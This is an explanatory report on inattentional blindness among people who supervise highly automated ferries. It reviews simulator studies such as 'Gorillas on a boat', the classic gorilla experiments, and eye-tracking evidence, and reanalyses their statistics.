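# Inattentional blindness among operators who supervise highly automated ships: what simulator studies show

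## What does a ship's supervisory operator do, and what is inattentional blindness?

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible, unexpected object or event because one's attention is elsewhere. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with short films and simple computer displays. It matters to shipping because of the supervisory operator, whose job is still taking shape. The operator watches over a ship that steers itself and steps in when the automation gets something wrong. The events that most need a human are often ones nobody planned for, which an absorbed observer tends to miss. In 2023 Norwegian researchers tested this by putting a gorilla aboard an automated ferry in a simulator, and half of their 32 participants did not report it.

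### The operator's job

A highly automated ship normally navigates itself, with people aboard or ashore as backup. The official term is maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), and the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for such vessels. A supervisory operator monitors the ship and intervenes only when needed. On today's automated ferries, the operator is usually aboard. For many of these ferries, there are plans to move the work to a remote operation centre, a room ashore where people monitor or steer ships (called a "shore control centre" in older papers).

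*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes four modes of work in a remote operation centre, taken from an international vocabulary standard. In strategic control, the operator instructs a whole fleet, for instance on how to save fuel. In tactical control, the operator changes one ship's route or speed while the automation keeps steering. In direct control, the operator overrides the automation, which may be necessary in a lock or at an awkward berth. In monitoring, the operator watches the ship, its automation and the surrounding water for anything unusual.

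The operator monitors the ship and its surroundings only through sensors and screens, which provide camera feeds, an electronic chart showing the ship and nearby traffic, machinery readings, and alarms. In *Rethinking Emergency Response on Autonomous Ferries*, the Swedish research institute RISE says that the lack of direct sensory input and physical presence complicates emergencies. The workstation can add other difficulties. Neurohr and colleagues mention small type, poor contrast, clutter, information overload, and weak warnings that a picture is out of date.

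One operator may also have to watch several ships. Park, Johnsen and colleagues (2025) write in *Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries* that cost is one reason for moving supervision ashore, because a centre can manage more vessels with fewer supervisors. Their workshop on a future centre for the Stockholm ferry MF Estelle identified alarms and closed-circuit television as tools for keeping supervisors aware of what is going on.

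A supervisory operator has little to do if the automation works. From 2027, the contract for the Lavik–Oppedal crossing, a busy ferry route in western Norway, requires the ferries to complete at least 10 percent of departures, and five consecutive days, without human intervention, according to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* (April 2026). By 2034 the requirement rises to 80 percent of departures and 20 consecutive days, so the people in the control room would watch for almost three weeks without needing to touch the controls.

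They still have a duty to step in. The operating company must log every manual override, and it faces penalties of up to 240 million Norwegian kroner if it misses the automation targets. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, argue in the same article that crews will still act in clear danger but may hesitate when a situation is ambiguous. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, and it concerns crews' willingness to act on something they have already noticed.

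Control can pass to the operator through a handover or a takeover. In a handover, the automation detects a problem and passes control to the operator. For example, in 2020 the Norwegian ferry Bastø Fosen VI began a six-month trial of automatic crossings with a fully staffed bridge. If the equipment detected a vessel or object on a collision course, an alarm would sound and the captain would take control, according to Kongsberg's *First adaptive transit on Bastø Fosen VI*. In a takeover, no alarm draws the operator's attention to the problem, so the operator has to notice it unaided. If a kayak crossed the same ferry's path and the equipment failed to detect it, the captain would have to spot the kayak, realise that the ferry was not going to avoid it, and take control. Usage of these terms varies, and the "takeover request" of Neurohr and colleagues is closer to a handover as defined here.

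### Where such ships stand in late 2026

MF Estelle, a 12-metre electric catamaran, entered service in central Stockholm in June 2023. It drove itself from the start, with a captain aboard to oversee it, according to Euronews' *Self-driving electric commuter ferry takes to the water on its maiden voyage* (2023). India Seatrade News' *‘World’s first’ remotely operated electric ferry wraps up trial in Sweden* reported that in a trial, held in 2024 or earlier, the ferry crossed a bay and docked by itself after somebody pressed a button in Trondheim, 600 kilometres away. The trade site Offshore Energy, however, described routine monitoring as one-way communication from the ferry to the company, which would let a person ashore watch but not intervene. RISE, writing in 2025 or later, still described unmanned operation supervised from land as something to expect in the future.

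The four electric Lavik–Oppedal ferries are much larger. Each is 120 metres long, with room for 120 cars and 399 passengers. The operating company, Fjord1, intends to monitor them from a new control centre in the town of Florø, according to Ferry Shipping News' *The Construction of the Autonomous Fjord1 Ferries Has Started* (2024).

The ships did not start service on 1 September 2026 as planned. Days earlier they were still at a Turkish yard, and Fjord1 was preparing to begin its contract with four existing ferries, according to Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* (2026). Fjord1 expected delivery during the autumn, followed by testing before each ship entered service. It is unclear whether any has arrived since. Maritimt's *New milestone for autonomous ferries in full-scale operation* called the delivery complete once the last two ships had been launched, but a launched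 ship may still be unfinished. Even the original schedule, which Workboat365 reported in 2024, did not include automatic crossing and docking until 2027 or autonomous navigation until 2028.

Remote operation has gone further on vessels without passengers. Norwegian authorities have permitted Reach Remote 1, an uncrewed vessel for underwater work, to operate entirely remotely with no support vessel nearby, according to OE Digital's *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations*. Supervision of passenger ferries from shore is still mostly a plan, so researchers have no long record of ordinary watches to study. This is one reason they use simulators.

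### What counts as inattentional blindness

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice an object under four conditions. The object must be fully visible, the person must be able to recognise it readily once they notice it, they must not be expecting it, and they must miss it because their attention is on something else rather than because of poor eyesight or a faint image. An operator shows inattentional blindness if, while reading an engine alarm, they never notice a swimmer crossing the middle of a sharp camera picture. If the swimmer is a few grey pixels at dusk, the miss is due more to the camera than to the operator's attention.

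The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who named the phenomenon in the 1990s, designed a test that separates these possibilities. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, describe how it works. Participants judge which arm of a briefly flashed cross is longer. On the fourth trial an extra object appears along with the cross, and the experimenter asks afterwards whether they saw anything else. On a final trial they ignore the cross and simply look for the object. The amount of inattentional blindness is a subtraction:

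*share who notice the object with full attention − share who notice it when it is unexpected*

The full-attention trial shows that the object was visible and recognisable, so the difference in noticing reflects where participants' attention was. About a quarter of participants missed the object when it appeared slightly to the side of where they were looking, and about three quarters missed it when the cross was off to the side and the object appeared exactly where they were looking.

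### The gorilla experiment of 1999

A flashed cross is very different from a moving scene on a monitor. In the 1970s, Ulric Neisser and his colleagues had tested something closer to such a scene, using films of ball games in which a woman carrying an open umbrella walked through the play. Only six of 28 viewers who were tracking one team's passes reported her, while people who watched with no task always did. But Neisser had superimposed several films, which made the figures see-through, and many psychologists suspected that the odd images explained the result.

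Simons and Chabris made 75-second videos in which three players in white and three in black moved around passing basketballs. After 44 to 48 seconds, either a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a full gorilla suit walked across the scene, in view for five seconds. Some videos were see-through, like Neisser's. The others were opaque, with everyone filmed together by a single camera. Each viewer followed one team and counted either all its passes (the easy task) or its bounce passes and aerial passes separately (the hard task). Afterwards the experimenter asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, then asked increasingly specific questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla, or a woman with an umbrella, walk across the screen.

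Of 228 viewers, nearly all of them undergraduates, the analysis kept 192. Most of the others already knew of the effect, had lost count or had not recorded their counts properly. The overall miss rate, meaning the share of participants who did not report the unexpected event, was 46 percent. It varied a good deal with the conditions:

| What differed | Lower miss rate | Higher miss rate |
|---|---|---|
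| Video | Opaque: 33% | See-through: 58% |
| Counting task | Easy: 36% | Hard: 55% |
| Unexpected event | Umbrella woman: 35% | Gorilla: 56% |
| Team followed (gorilla videos only) | Black: 42% | White: 73% |

The see-through images made viewers more likely to miss the event, but a third missed it even without them. In an extra version, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest. It was in view for nine seconds, and half of twelve new viewers still missed it. Counting errors were only weakly related to noticing the event, so neglecting the count does not fully explain why some viewers noticed it.

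In the gorilla study, the miss rate ranged from zero to 92 percent across sixteen combinations of conditions, a spread that the popular summary, "half of people miss the gorilla", leaves out. Each combination had only twelve people, so no single one deserves much weight. Most of the evidence that a harder task makes people miss more came from the see-through videos. In the opaque videos, which are the most like a real camera feed, the harder counting task raised misses only from 29 to 38 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce.

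Viewers who followed the black team were much more likely to notice the black gorilla than those who followed the white team. This suggests that noticing depends on a person's attentional set, the features or categories they are currently looking for. Simons and Chabris also allow that viewers following the white team may have been ignoring anything dark. Under either explanation, an operator scanning for boats might be poorly prepared to notice something that does not look like one.

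Miss rates are based on what people report, so some people who are counted as missing an object may have seen it and forgotten it before they were asked. This alternative explanation is called inattentional amnesia. Simons and Chabris argue against it using an older umbrella-woman experiment, in which 35 percent of viewers reported the woman when the film ran to its end and 33 percent did when it stopped just after she had left. Only 7 percent reported her when it stopped while she was still in the middle of the court. If forgetting explained these misses, it would have to be almost instantaneous, and a glimpse forgotten that quickly would be of little use to an operator anyway.

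In later tests, on ships and elsewhere, participants also do an absorbing task, encounter one event without warning, and then answer questions that move from the general to the specific. Once participants have been asked about a gorilla, they watch for unexpected events, so each person provides only one clean observation and small samples leave wide margins of error. The 1999 viewers were also students watching a film for just over a minute, with no ship to supervise and no need to act on anything they noticed.

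### Other ways of missing something

Inattentional blindness is only one possible explanation when a ferry runs down a boat that was in plain view. Several other failures look much the same from the outside but call for different remedies.

Change blindness is the failure to notice that something differs from one view to the next. For example, an operator might look away from a camera feed to check the chart and, on looking back, not notice that a buoy's light has gone out. Noticing the change requires comparing the view with memory, whereas a gorilla is visible in a single view. Attention alone does not prevent change blindness. Simons and Chabris cite an experiment in which people giving directions to a stranger often failed to notice that a different person had replaced the stranger while a door was being carried between them.

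Vigilance declines over time even when people know what they are looking for. An operator watching a thermal camera for small craft may catch nearly all of them in the first half hour of a night watch and fewer in the third hour. Inattentional blindness can occur without a long watch or a tired observer; the gorilla walked on less than a minute into the task.

Operators over-rely on automation when they trust it too much. For example, if a collision-avoidance system has steered around every pleasure boat for months, an operator who sees a yacht closing in may leave it to the system, unaware that the system has not detected the yacht. The operator noticed the yacht but misjudged the system. Aalberg studies this kind of failure, examining whether bridge officers' trust in automation matches its actual reliability, according to Ocean Autonomy Cluster. Overreliance can also keep operators from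 seeing a vessel in the first place, if they stop checking the camera.

Situation awareness is the broadest of these ideas. It means perceiving what is around, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, and a person can lose it at any of these steps. Inattentional blindness disrupts the first step, perception. But an operator who has seen a cargo ship, read its speed correctly and followed it on the chart for ten minutes can still fail to realize that the ferry, now slowing for the quay, will be in its way.

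## How was the gorilla experiment on an automated ferry done, and what did it find?

In the 1999 gorilla experiment, viewers counted passes in a film. *Gorillas on a boat* (Veitch and Alsos, 2023) used a task closer to a real job. Each of 32 participants supervised either one or three simulated passenger ferries that steered themselves, and one of the passengers was a gorilla. Sixteen participants did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. The study found that missing the gorilla was correlated with the number of ferries supervised, but not with being a gamer or a navigator, or with whether the scenario lasted 5 or 30 minutes.

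### The laboratory

Erik Veitch and Ole Andreas Alsos did this work at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, which runs the Shore Control Lab for studying remote operation. Veitch's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023), describes the lab as a full-scale prototype of a remote operation centre. *NTNU Shore Control Lab* (Alsos and colleagues, 2022) describes a control room where operators can monitor and steer a fleet, a separate section where researchers instruct the operators and record what they do, and an adjoining observation room where visitors can follow an experiment. The university also has two electric ferries, milliAmpere1 and milliAmpere2, and a ferry simulator called Autoferry Gemini.

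The simulator lets researchers stage events that are too rare or dangerous to study on the water. Alsos, the head of the lab, gave kayakers on a collision course, passengers falling overboard and fires as examples in Computer Weekly's *What Norwegians are learning as they pioneer autonomous ships*. Operators can see and hear the simulation but can't feel the ferry move. They can wear glasses that track their eyes and wristbands that measure heart rate and skin conductance, which the lab uses as signs of stress. Alsos called where a person looks "a good indication of where they have their attention". The 12 people who looked at the gorilla but did not report it cast some doubt on that assumption.

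### Probably the same sessions as another experiment

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the same group on how well operators take control of a ferry that is heading for a collision. The design was almost the same as that of the gorilla study, with 32 participants and comparisons of gamers with navigators, 5 minutes of monitoring with 30, and one ferry with three. It had two further factors, which were how many seconds the operator had to act and whether a decision support system (software that points out hazards or suggests actions) was available.

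Several details suggest that the gorilla study and the collision experiment used the same 32 people in the same sessions. In an earlier version of the paper on the collision experiment, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) labelled two of the factors "Vigilance" and "Multitasking", as Veitch and Alsos do in the gorilla study. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, analysed collision data from 32 participants and described the data as part of "a much larger experiment" in the Shore Control Lab. They also mention, and then set aside, controls for the cameras that showed the passengers aboard. These cameras would be of little use in a collision study, but the gorilla study needed them because the gorilla appeared among the passengers.

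Weaker evidence suggests that the sessions were not shared. Cheng and colleagues do not mention a gorilla, and they list simulator logs, interviews, questionnaires and video among their data, but not eye tracking. Veitch's thesis includes the collision paper but not the gorilla paper. Neither omission would be strange if the group had divided one large experiment among several publications, so the sessions were probably shared, though this is not confirmed.

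If the same people took part in both the gorilla study and the collision experiment, agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent samples, especially since the group was small. It would also matter what else the participants were dealing with when the gorilla appeared, because Veitch and colleagues gave each person two emergencies, first a handover and then a takeover. The data that Veitch (2023) deposited accordingly cover two scenarios per participant. A gorilla that boarded during a quiet crossing would be a fair test of monitoring, but an operator who missed it while a boat was heading for the ferry might have had their priorities right.

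### The operator's task

Cheng and colleagues describe the collision experiment's set-up in detail. Most of what follows applies to the gorilla study only if the two experiments were run in the same sessions.

The participants were 27 men and five women aged 18 to 65. Sixteen were navigators who held Norwegian licences and worked aboard coastal ferries; 11 of them had the class of licence that carries no tonnage limit. The other 16 regularly played video games on a computer or console. Automated ships are so new that few seafarers have supervised one. Cheng and colleagues wanted to know whether gamers, who lack navigators' knowledge of traffic and ship handling, could apply their practice with simulated worlds to the task.

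The simulated ferry was a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, which NTNU designed to carry passengers across a 100-metre canal in Trondheim and tested over three weeks in 2022. It was 8.4 metres long and shuttled across the canal at 3 knots while 7-metre boats travelled along it at about 5 knots. Participants had three kinds of view. The first was a map of the whole canal, with conventional boats in pink and the automated ferries in green. The second showed each ferry's surroundings, heading, and ports of departure and destination. The third, the main view for manoeuvring, included the ferry's speed and a list of messages from the automation, for example that the ferry was docking or that a boat had come within range of its sensors.

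For most of a session, participants only had to keep watching. They had a control panel for switching the ferry from automatic to manual, a joystick for steering it, and buttons for changing cameras. At the critical moment, the ferry stopped to let one boat pass, which put it in the path of a second.

Cheng and colleagues chose 5 and 30 minutes because earlier psychological research suggested that people stay vigilant for the first five minutes but probably not after 20 to 30. These times refer to how long a participant monitored the ferry before the two boats created the danger, which may differ from how long they had been watching when the gorilla appeared. If the gorilla boarded in the third minute of every session, for instance, participants in both conditions would have been watching for the same length of time when it appeared, and comparing them would not show the effect of a long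 watch.

The one-ferry and three-ferry conditions differed in more than the number of ferries. People supervising one ferry watched fewer than ten other boats and could stay in the main view throughout, while people supervising three had fifteen boats to track and had to switch the main view between ferries, deciding each time whether anything needed their attention. If the gorilla study used the same conditions, its "multitasking" factor combined more ferries, heavier traffic and constant switching, and no analysis could separate their effects.

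### The gorilla

The unexpected event was a gorilla travelling as a passenger on the ferry. The operator was responsible for the passengers, but the gorilla had nothing to do with steering or traffic. In the 1999 film, the gorilla had walked through the middle of the action that viewers were following.

The misses are more surprising if the gorilla looked large on the screen, stayed there for a long time and appeared in a camera view that the participant had open. Veitch and Alsos do not give any of these details in their abstract. At 3 knots, the simulated ferry would take about 65 seconds to travel 100 metres, so a gorilla that rode across once would have been aboard for at least a minute, compared with five seconds in view in the original film. But a participant who kept the map open for the whole crossing would have had no chance to see it.

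A miss of that kind would not count as inattentional blindness. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 16 people who did not report the gorilla looked directly at it, so it must have been on their screens. The other four may have seen it only from the corner of an eye, or it may never have been in front of them. Even if it was never in front of any of those four and they are excluded, 12 of the remaining 28 people, or 43 percent, looked at the gorilla without reporting it.

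Veitch and Alsos counted people as having missed the gorilla if they did not report it. In the collision experiment, researchers interviewed the participants and asked, among other things, whether they had noticed any danger. A question about the gorilla would have fitted into the same interview, and its wording could have changed the count. People who saw the gorilla may well talk about the boats instead if they are asked "Did anything unusual happen?" after a simulated near-collision, and those who took it for a joke or a programming error may not mention it. A direct question about a gorilla would identify both groups, but it might also prompt a few people to claim that they had seen it when they had not.

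The 50 percent is also a raw miss rate. It is not adjusted, as Mack and Rock's rates were, for misses that occur even with full attention. A few people might miss a small, blurred gorilla in the corner of a camera picture even with no ferry to supervise. This is less of a concern for the 12 who looked straight at the gorilla, although they too might have failed to recognise it in a poor image.

### The number of ferries

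Veitch and Alsos summarise the result for one and three ferries in their abstract as a "positive correlation to multitasking". It is unclear whether this means that people with three ferries missed the gorilla more often or noticed it more often.

The positive correlation probably means that operators with more ferries missed the gorilla more often, since the paper is about inattentional blindness. Viewers with the harder counting task also missed more in 1999, and Veitch and colleagues found that people with three ferries performed worse in the collision experiment. The opposite is still possible, because an operator with one ferry could settle on the main view, while an operator with three had to keep switching views and might have come across the gorilla that way. The two readings would lead to opposite advice on staffing, because operators would be more likely to overlook something with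 more ships under the first reading and with a single quiet ship under the second.

If people supervising three ferries did miss the gorilla more often, the cause could still be the cameras rather than attention. A gorilla on one of three ferries is on screen only when the operator has selected that ferry, which would be about a third of the time if the operator divided attention evenly. The eye tracking shows that at most four of the 16 misses could have happened this way, but in a study this small, four people can make the difference between a clear result and a doubtful one.

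### What 32 people can show

The miss rate of half among the 32 participants is a rough estimate of how often operators in general would miss the gorilla. If the participants were a random sample from some larger population, the 95 percent confidence interval for that population's miss rate would be about 32 to 68 percent. The overall miss rate that Simons and Chabris found lies within this range, as do their separate rates for opaque and see-through videos. The ferry study therefore fits the familiar claim that half of people miss the gorilla, but it would fit a rate of a third or two thirds nearly as well. The gaze estimate, 12 of 16 or 75 percent, is even less precise, with an interval of about 48 to 93 percent.

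These intervals account only for chance in who took part, not for differences between the participants and the people who will eventually do the job. If the sample was the one Cheng and colleagues describe, half the participants were gamers and the other half worked aboard ferries rather than ashore.

Comparisons within the sample are weaker because each one divides the 32 people into two groups. Suppose each group had 16 members, as the gamers and navigators did in the collision experiment. The 16 misses could then be split evenly, with eight in each group, or unevenly. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the groups do not really differ. Researchers usually call a difference significant when this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05.

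| Misses in the two groups | Miss rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 50% and 50% | 1.00 |
| 9 and 7 | 56% and 44% | 0.72 |
| 10 and 6 | 63% and 38% | 0.29 |
| 11 and 5 | 69% and 31% | 0.08 |
| 12 and 4 | 75% and 25% | 0.01 |

The difference between gamers and navigators would have been statistically significant only if those who missed the gorilla had split 12 to 4 or wider. If 11 gamers and five navigators had missed it, the gamers' miss rate would have been more than twice the navigators', but the test would still have found no significant difference. "No correlation" with skillset therefore does not mean that the two groups performed alike. Even an equal split would be compatible with a true difference of about 30 percentage points in either direction.

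An experiment of this size had a good chance of detecting a very large difference between gamers and navigators, but it would probably have overlooked a somewhat smaller one. If 65 percent of all gamers but only 35 percent of all navigators would miss the gorilla, 16 misses among 32 people would split at least 12 to 4, enough to detect the difference, only about 23 percent of the time. If the true rates were 75 and 25 percent, that figure would rise to about 71 percent. The same limit applies to the comparison between 5 and 30 minutes.

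The positive result for the number of ferries also needs caution, because its strength depends partly on the choice of test. An ordinary correlation, or a chi-squared test without a correction for small samples, gives a split of 11 to 5 a p-value of about 0.03, which would count as significant, but Fisher's test does not find the split significant. Veitch and Alsos also examined at least three factors. If none of the three had any effect, at least one would still produce a split of 11 to 5 or wider about one time in five. For a split of 12 to 4 or wider, the chance would be less than one in 25. A correlation with workload is plausible on other grounds, but this result alone is suggestive at best.

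The experiment was too small to show how factors combine. For example, operators with three ferries might be especially likely to miss things late in a long watch, or navigators might cope with three ferries better than gamers do. Dividing 32 people by skillset, duration and number of ferries leaves about four in each combination, so one more or one fewer person missing the gorilla would change that group's miss rate by about 25 percentage points.

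To detect a true difference between 65 and 35 percent four times out of five, researchers would need about 50 people in each group, roughly three times as many as Veitch and Alsos had. With about 100 people in total, the interval for the overall miss rate would also narrow to 10 points either side of 50 percent. However, every extra observation requires another participant, and licensed navigators are harder to recruit than undergraduates.

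## If an operator looked straight at something, did they see it?

*Gorillas on a boat* found that 12 of the 16 participants who did not report the gorilla on the ferry had looked directly at it. This may undermine gaze as a measure of attention, but how far depends on what counts as a look in the eye-tracking data and whether the people who did not report the gorilla really failed to see it.

### From eye position to a "look"

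Eye-tracking glasses light the eyes with infrared and film them with small cameras. The wearer usually calibrates the glasses first by looking at a few known points, which lets the software match each eye position to a direction. Another camera films the scene ahead, and the software marks on that film where the wearer was looking. In *Use of Eye-Tracking Technology to Determine Differences Between Perceptual and Actual Navigational Performance* (2025), an experiment on a simulated ship's bridge, seafarers wore glasses that take at least 50 measurements a second and are accurate to about half a degree.

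The eyes move in quick jumps, during which people take in very little, and pause in between. The software counts a pause as a fixation if the measured gaze stays nearly still for long enough. Researchers choose the minimum duration, often around a tenth of a second, which is five measurements at 50 a second. They then outline areas of interest, such as the radar screen or the window, and add up the fixations in each. The bridge experiment had 27 of these areas.

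A gorilla in a camera feed is harder to outline than a radar screen because it moves across the picture while the operator's head is also moving. *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation* (Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues, 2023) solved the problem of head movement with software that recognises markers on the screens and works out where on the screens each gaze point fell. A person or program must also follow a moving object's outline through the recording.

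The operators in that study sat 1.25 metres from their screens, where an error of half a degree is about 11 millimetres. If a gorilla were 2 centimetres tall on the screen, the error would be more than half its height, and a look at the next passenger could be counted as a look at the gorilla. Sharp vision covers roughly two degrees, or 4 centimetres at that distance, so a person could also see the gorilla clearly while the recorded gaze point lay just beside it. A longer minimum duration would also discard quick glances that a shorter one would keep.

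Høstmark and colleagues could not use two of their eight recordings, and they left another two out of their analysis of the most critical minutes because the data were poor. If a recording shows no look, that is therefore only weak evidence that nobody looked, unless the recording is known to be good.

### Why the eyes can rest on something that attention passes over

People mostly look at what they are attending to, but they can also attend to something else. A driver looking at a traffic light can watch a cyclist from the corner of an eye. Attention also selects particular objects and features rather than everything where a person is looking. This is why people in Mack and Rock's flashed-cross tests could miss an object that appeared exactly where they were looking.

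People can also look straight at a slower, moving object without noticing it. Ward and Scholl (2014), in *Inattentional blindness reflects limitations on perception, not memory*, told people to keep their eyes on a small square in the middle of a screen while counting how often white letters crossed the midline. A grey cross then travelled along the midline for five seconds and passed directly behind the square. Of the 197 people in the analysis, 100 did not notice it. They took part online without eye trackers, so some may have looked away, but the cross passed through the centre of vision of anyone who followed the instruction.

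Attentional set, meaning the features a person is looking for, also affects what people notice, as it did for the viewers who followed one team in 1999. In one experiment in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), participants counted how often either the black or the white squares bounced off the edges of a display. When an extra shape appeared in the colour they were following, 29 percent missed it, compared with 87 percent when it appeared in the colour they were ignoring.

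A ferry operator has no colour to follow, but may still look at the deck with a narrow question in mind, such as whether everyone has finished boarding. The operator could answer that question at a glance and mistake the gorilla for another passenger in a dark coat. Such an operator would have seen the figure without recognising it as a gorilla. This might explain some of the 12 misses, though nobody has tested it.

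*An Investigation of Inattentional Blindness* (2023) concluded that how closely gaze and noticing are linked depends on the task. In its second experiment, which changed the contrast of the objects on the screen, looking at the unexpected object was closely associated with reporting it. Because the link varies by task, it is risky to apply a figure from a laboratory display to a camera feed.

### Radiologists and a gorilla in the lung

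The best-known demonstration with experts comes from medicine. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small bright spots that may be cancer. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that each radiologist read five scans. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules on average. The researchers had inserted a gorilla into the last scan. It was 48 times larger than the average nodule and faded in and out near a nodule over five images.

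Twenty of the 24 radiologists, or 83 percent, did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 looked directly at it. The images that contained it were on the screen for an average of 5.8 seconds, but the radiologists may have looked at the gorilla itself for much less time. Even if all four radiologists who reported the gorilla had looked directly at it, 12 of the 16 who looked, or 75 percent, would have missed it.

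The gorilla may have been easy to overlook because it was dark and the radiologists were searching for bright nodules. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, suggest that radiologists searching for something light might be more likely to notice light anomalies than dark ones. Operators supervising a ferry are not searching for one kind of spot, so the radiologists' miss rate is a poor guide to how often operators would miss something. The useful parallel is that trained people doing familiar work also looked at a large, odd object without reporting it.

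Drew and colleagues put a gorilla only in the last scan, so the radiologists had not been alerted by an earlier one. Hults and colleagues criticise another radiology study for putting gorillas in three images. They also count a miss as inattentional blindness only if people can do their main task without detecting the object. The ferry study meets this condition less clearly, because a supervisory operator has to watch for anything unusual and some participants may have been keeping a little attention free for surprises. The cause of the misses is therefore less certain, though they are still worrying.

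### What a look is worth

Suppose that a remote operation centre tracked its operators' eyes and assumed that they knew about anything they had looked at. To judge such a system, one would need to know how many of all the people who looked at the gorilla missed it. The abstract of *Gorillas on a boat* gives the number of lookers only among those who missed it. If *n* is the number of lookers among the 16 who noticed, then:

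*share of lookers who missed the gorilla = 12 / (12 + n)*

| People who noticed the gorilla and had looked at it (*n*) | Everyone who had looked | Share of lookers who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28 | 43% |
| 12 | 24 | 50% |
| 8 | 20 | 60% |

Since *n* cannot exceed 16, the share in this sample was at least 43 percent. *n* is probably close to 16, because people tend to look at something odd they have glimpsed. But with only 28 lookers, the 95 percent confidence interval around 43 percent runs from about 24 to 63 percent. Tracker error could also lower the figure. If four of the 12 had actually looked at a neighbouring passenger, 8 of 24 lookers, or a third, would have missed the gorilla.

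Looking at the gorilla was therefore weak evidence of having noticed it. Half of all participants missed it, so learning that someone had looked at it would reduce the chance that they had missed it from 50 percent to 43 percent at best. If only 12 of those who noticed it had looked at it, the chance would stay at 50 percent.

The system could instead warn operators about things they had not looked at. On the ferry, such warnings would have reached at most four of the 16 people who missed the gorilla. The system could also warn only about objects its sensors had detected, so it would not help with a kayak that the sensors had missed, which is when the operator has to take over.

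### Could they have seen it and forgotten?

Inattentional amnesia is hard to rule out completely. The surest test would be to ask people to report the event while they can still see it, but people who are told to do this start looking for surprises, and the effect shrinks or disappears. Ward and Scholl avoided this problem by leading people to expect the wrong thing.

The idea came from an accident in the laboratory. Scholl and a colleague, Steve Most, were running sessions in which a red cross moved across the screen. While Scholl was out of the room, Most switched the computers to a green triangle. Scholl came back, watched two participants' screens for the red cross, saw nothing unusual, and concluded that the program had a bug.

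In the first of their two experiments, Ward and Scholl told the 100 people who had missed the grey cross what they had missed, warned them to watch for further unexpected events, and showed them the cross twice more. On the final trial, a black letter E crossed the screen in the opposite direction, and Ward and Scholl questioned people as soon as it had gone. Twenty-nine of the 100 missed the E. In a comparison group that was shown the grey cross again on that trial, 16 of 100 missed it.

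The second experiment gave people even less time to forget what they had seen. Another 100 people who had missed a first object were told to press the space bar as soon as they saw anything different or unexpected, even in the middle of a trial. Thirteen of them neither pressed the key for a new kind of object nor reported it afterwards, compared with four of 100 who saw a familiar one. Among people who had already used the key for an earlier object, the figures were 12 percent for a new kind of object and 1 percent for a familiar one.

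Ward and Scholl conclude that inattentional blindness is a failure to perceive in the moment. Their results make forgetting an unlikely explanation for the people who missed an object while they had a finger on the key. But only 13 of the 100 people who had missed the first object did this, and the experiment cannot show that all the original misses had the same cause. The later trials also test divided attention by Hults and colleagues' definition, since people by then knew that something might appear. A person who had a vague impression of something, but was not sure enough to press the key, would also have counted as a miss.

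The more useful finding for ferry operators is that a warning about one kind of hazard does not necessarily prepare people for another, even when they know that surprises are possible.

### Could they have seen something and not said so?

Nartker and colleagues examined the vague impressions directly in five online experiments with about 25,000 people. They first asked the usual question of whether people had noticed anything unusual. They then told everyone there had been an extra object, or asked about its features, and had people guess if they did not know.

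In the first experiment, a red line flashed for a fifth of a second beside a cross, and 107 of 374 people said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these 107 had to choose whether the line had been on the left or the right, 64 percent chose correctly, against the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the last experiment, which was more like a camera feed, a green or orange shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted bounces. Those who said they had not noticed it did only slightly better than chance on its colour and shape, equivalent to about 52 percent correct for colour and 54 or 55 percent for shape. They did no better than chance on which side it had been.

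The researchers also asked the usual question of people who had seen no extra object, which earlier studies had rarely if ever done. This let them separate how well people could tell whether a shape had been there from how readily they said "yes". In the last experiment, 71 percent of people who had the shape on their screens said yes, and so did 7 percent of people who did not. Signal detection theory turns these two rates into a measure of sensitivity, *d′*, and a measure of bias, *c*:

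*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Here *d′* is 2.0 and *c* is 0.45. A *c* of zero would mean no leaning either way, and a positive *c* means that people leaned towards "no". With the same sensitivity and no leaning, the miss rate would have been about 16 percent instead of 29 percent, but 16 percent of people would also have reported a shape that was never there.

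Nartker and colleagues see this as evidence that inattention weakens awareness without abolishing it. The reviewers, whose comments were published with the paper, were less convinced. One recalculated the miss rates by counting correct answers beyond those expected from guessing as people who had noticed. In the first experiment, 68 people chose the correct side and 39 the wrong one, which suggests about 39 lucky guesses and 29 people with some information. Counting those 29 people as having noticed reduces the miss rate from 29 to 21 percent. In the last experiment, the same calculation changes the miss rate by less than three percentage points.

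The other reviewer asked whether the correct guesses might come from unconscious processing, as when a hidden image influences a person's choice even though they say they saw nothing. Nartker and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it more likely that people consciously saw something. They also reject the recalculated miss rates, which assume that a person either saw the object or did not, because they think seeing comes in degrees.

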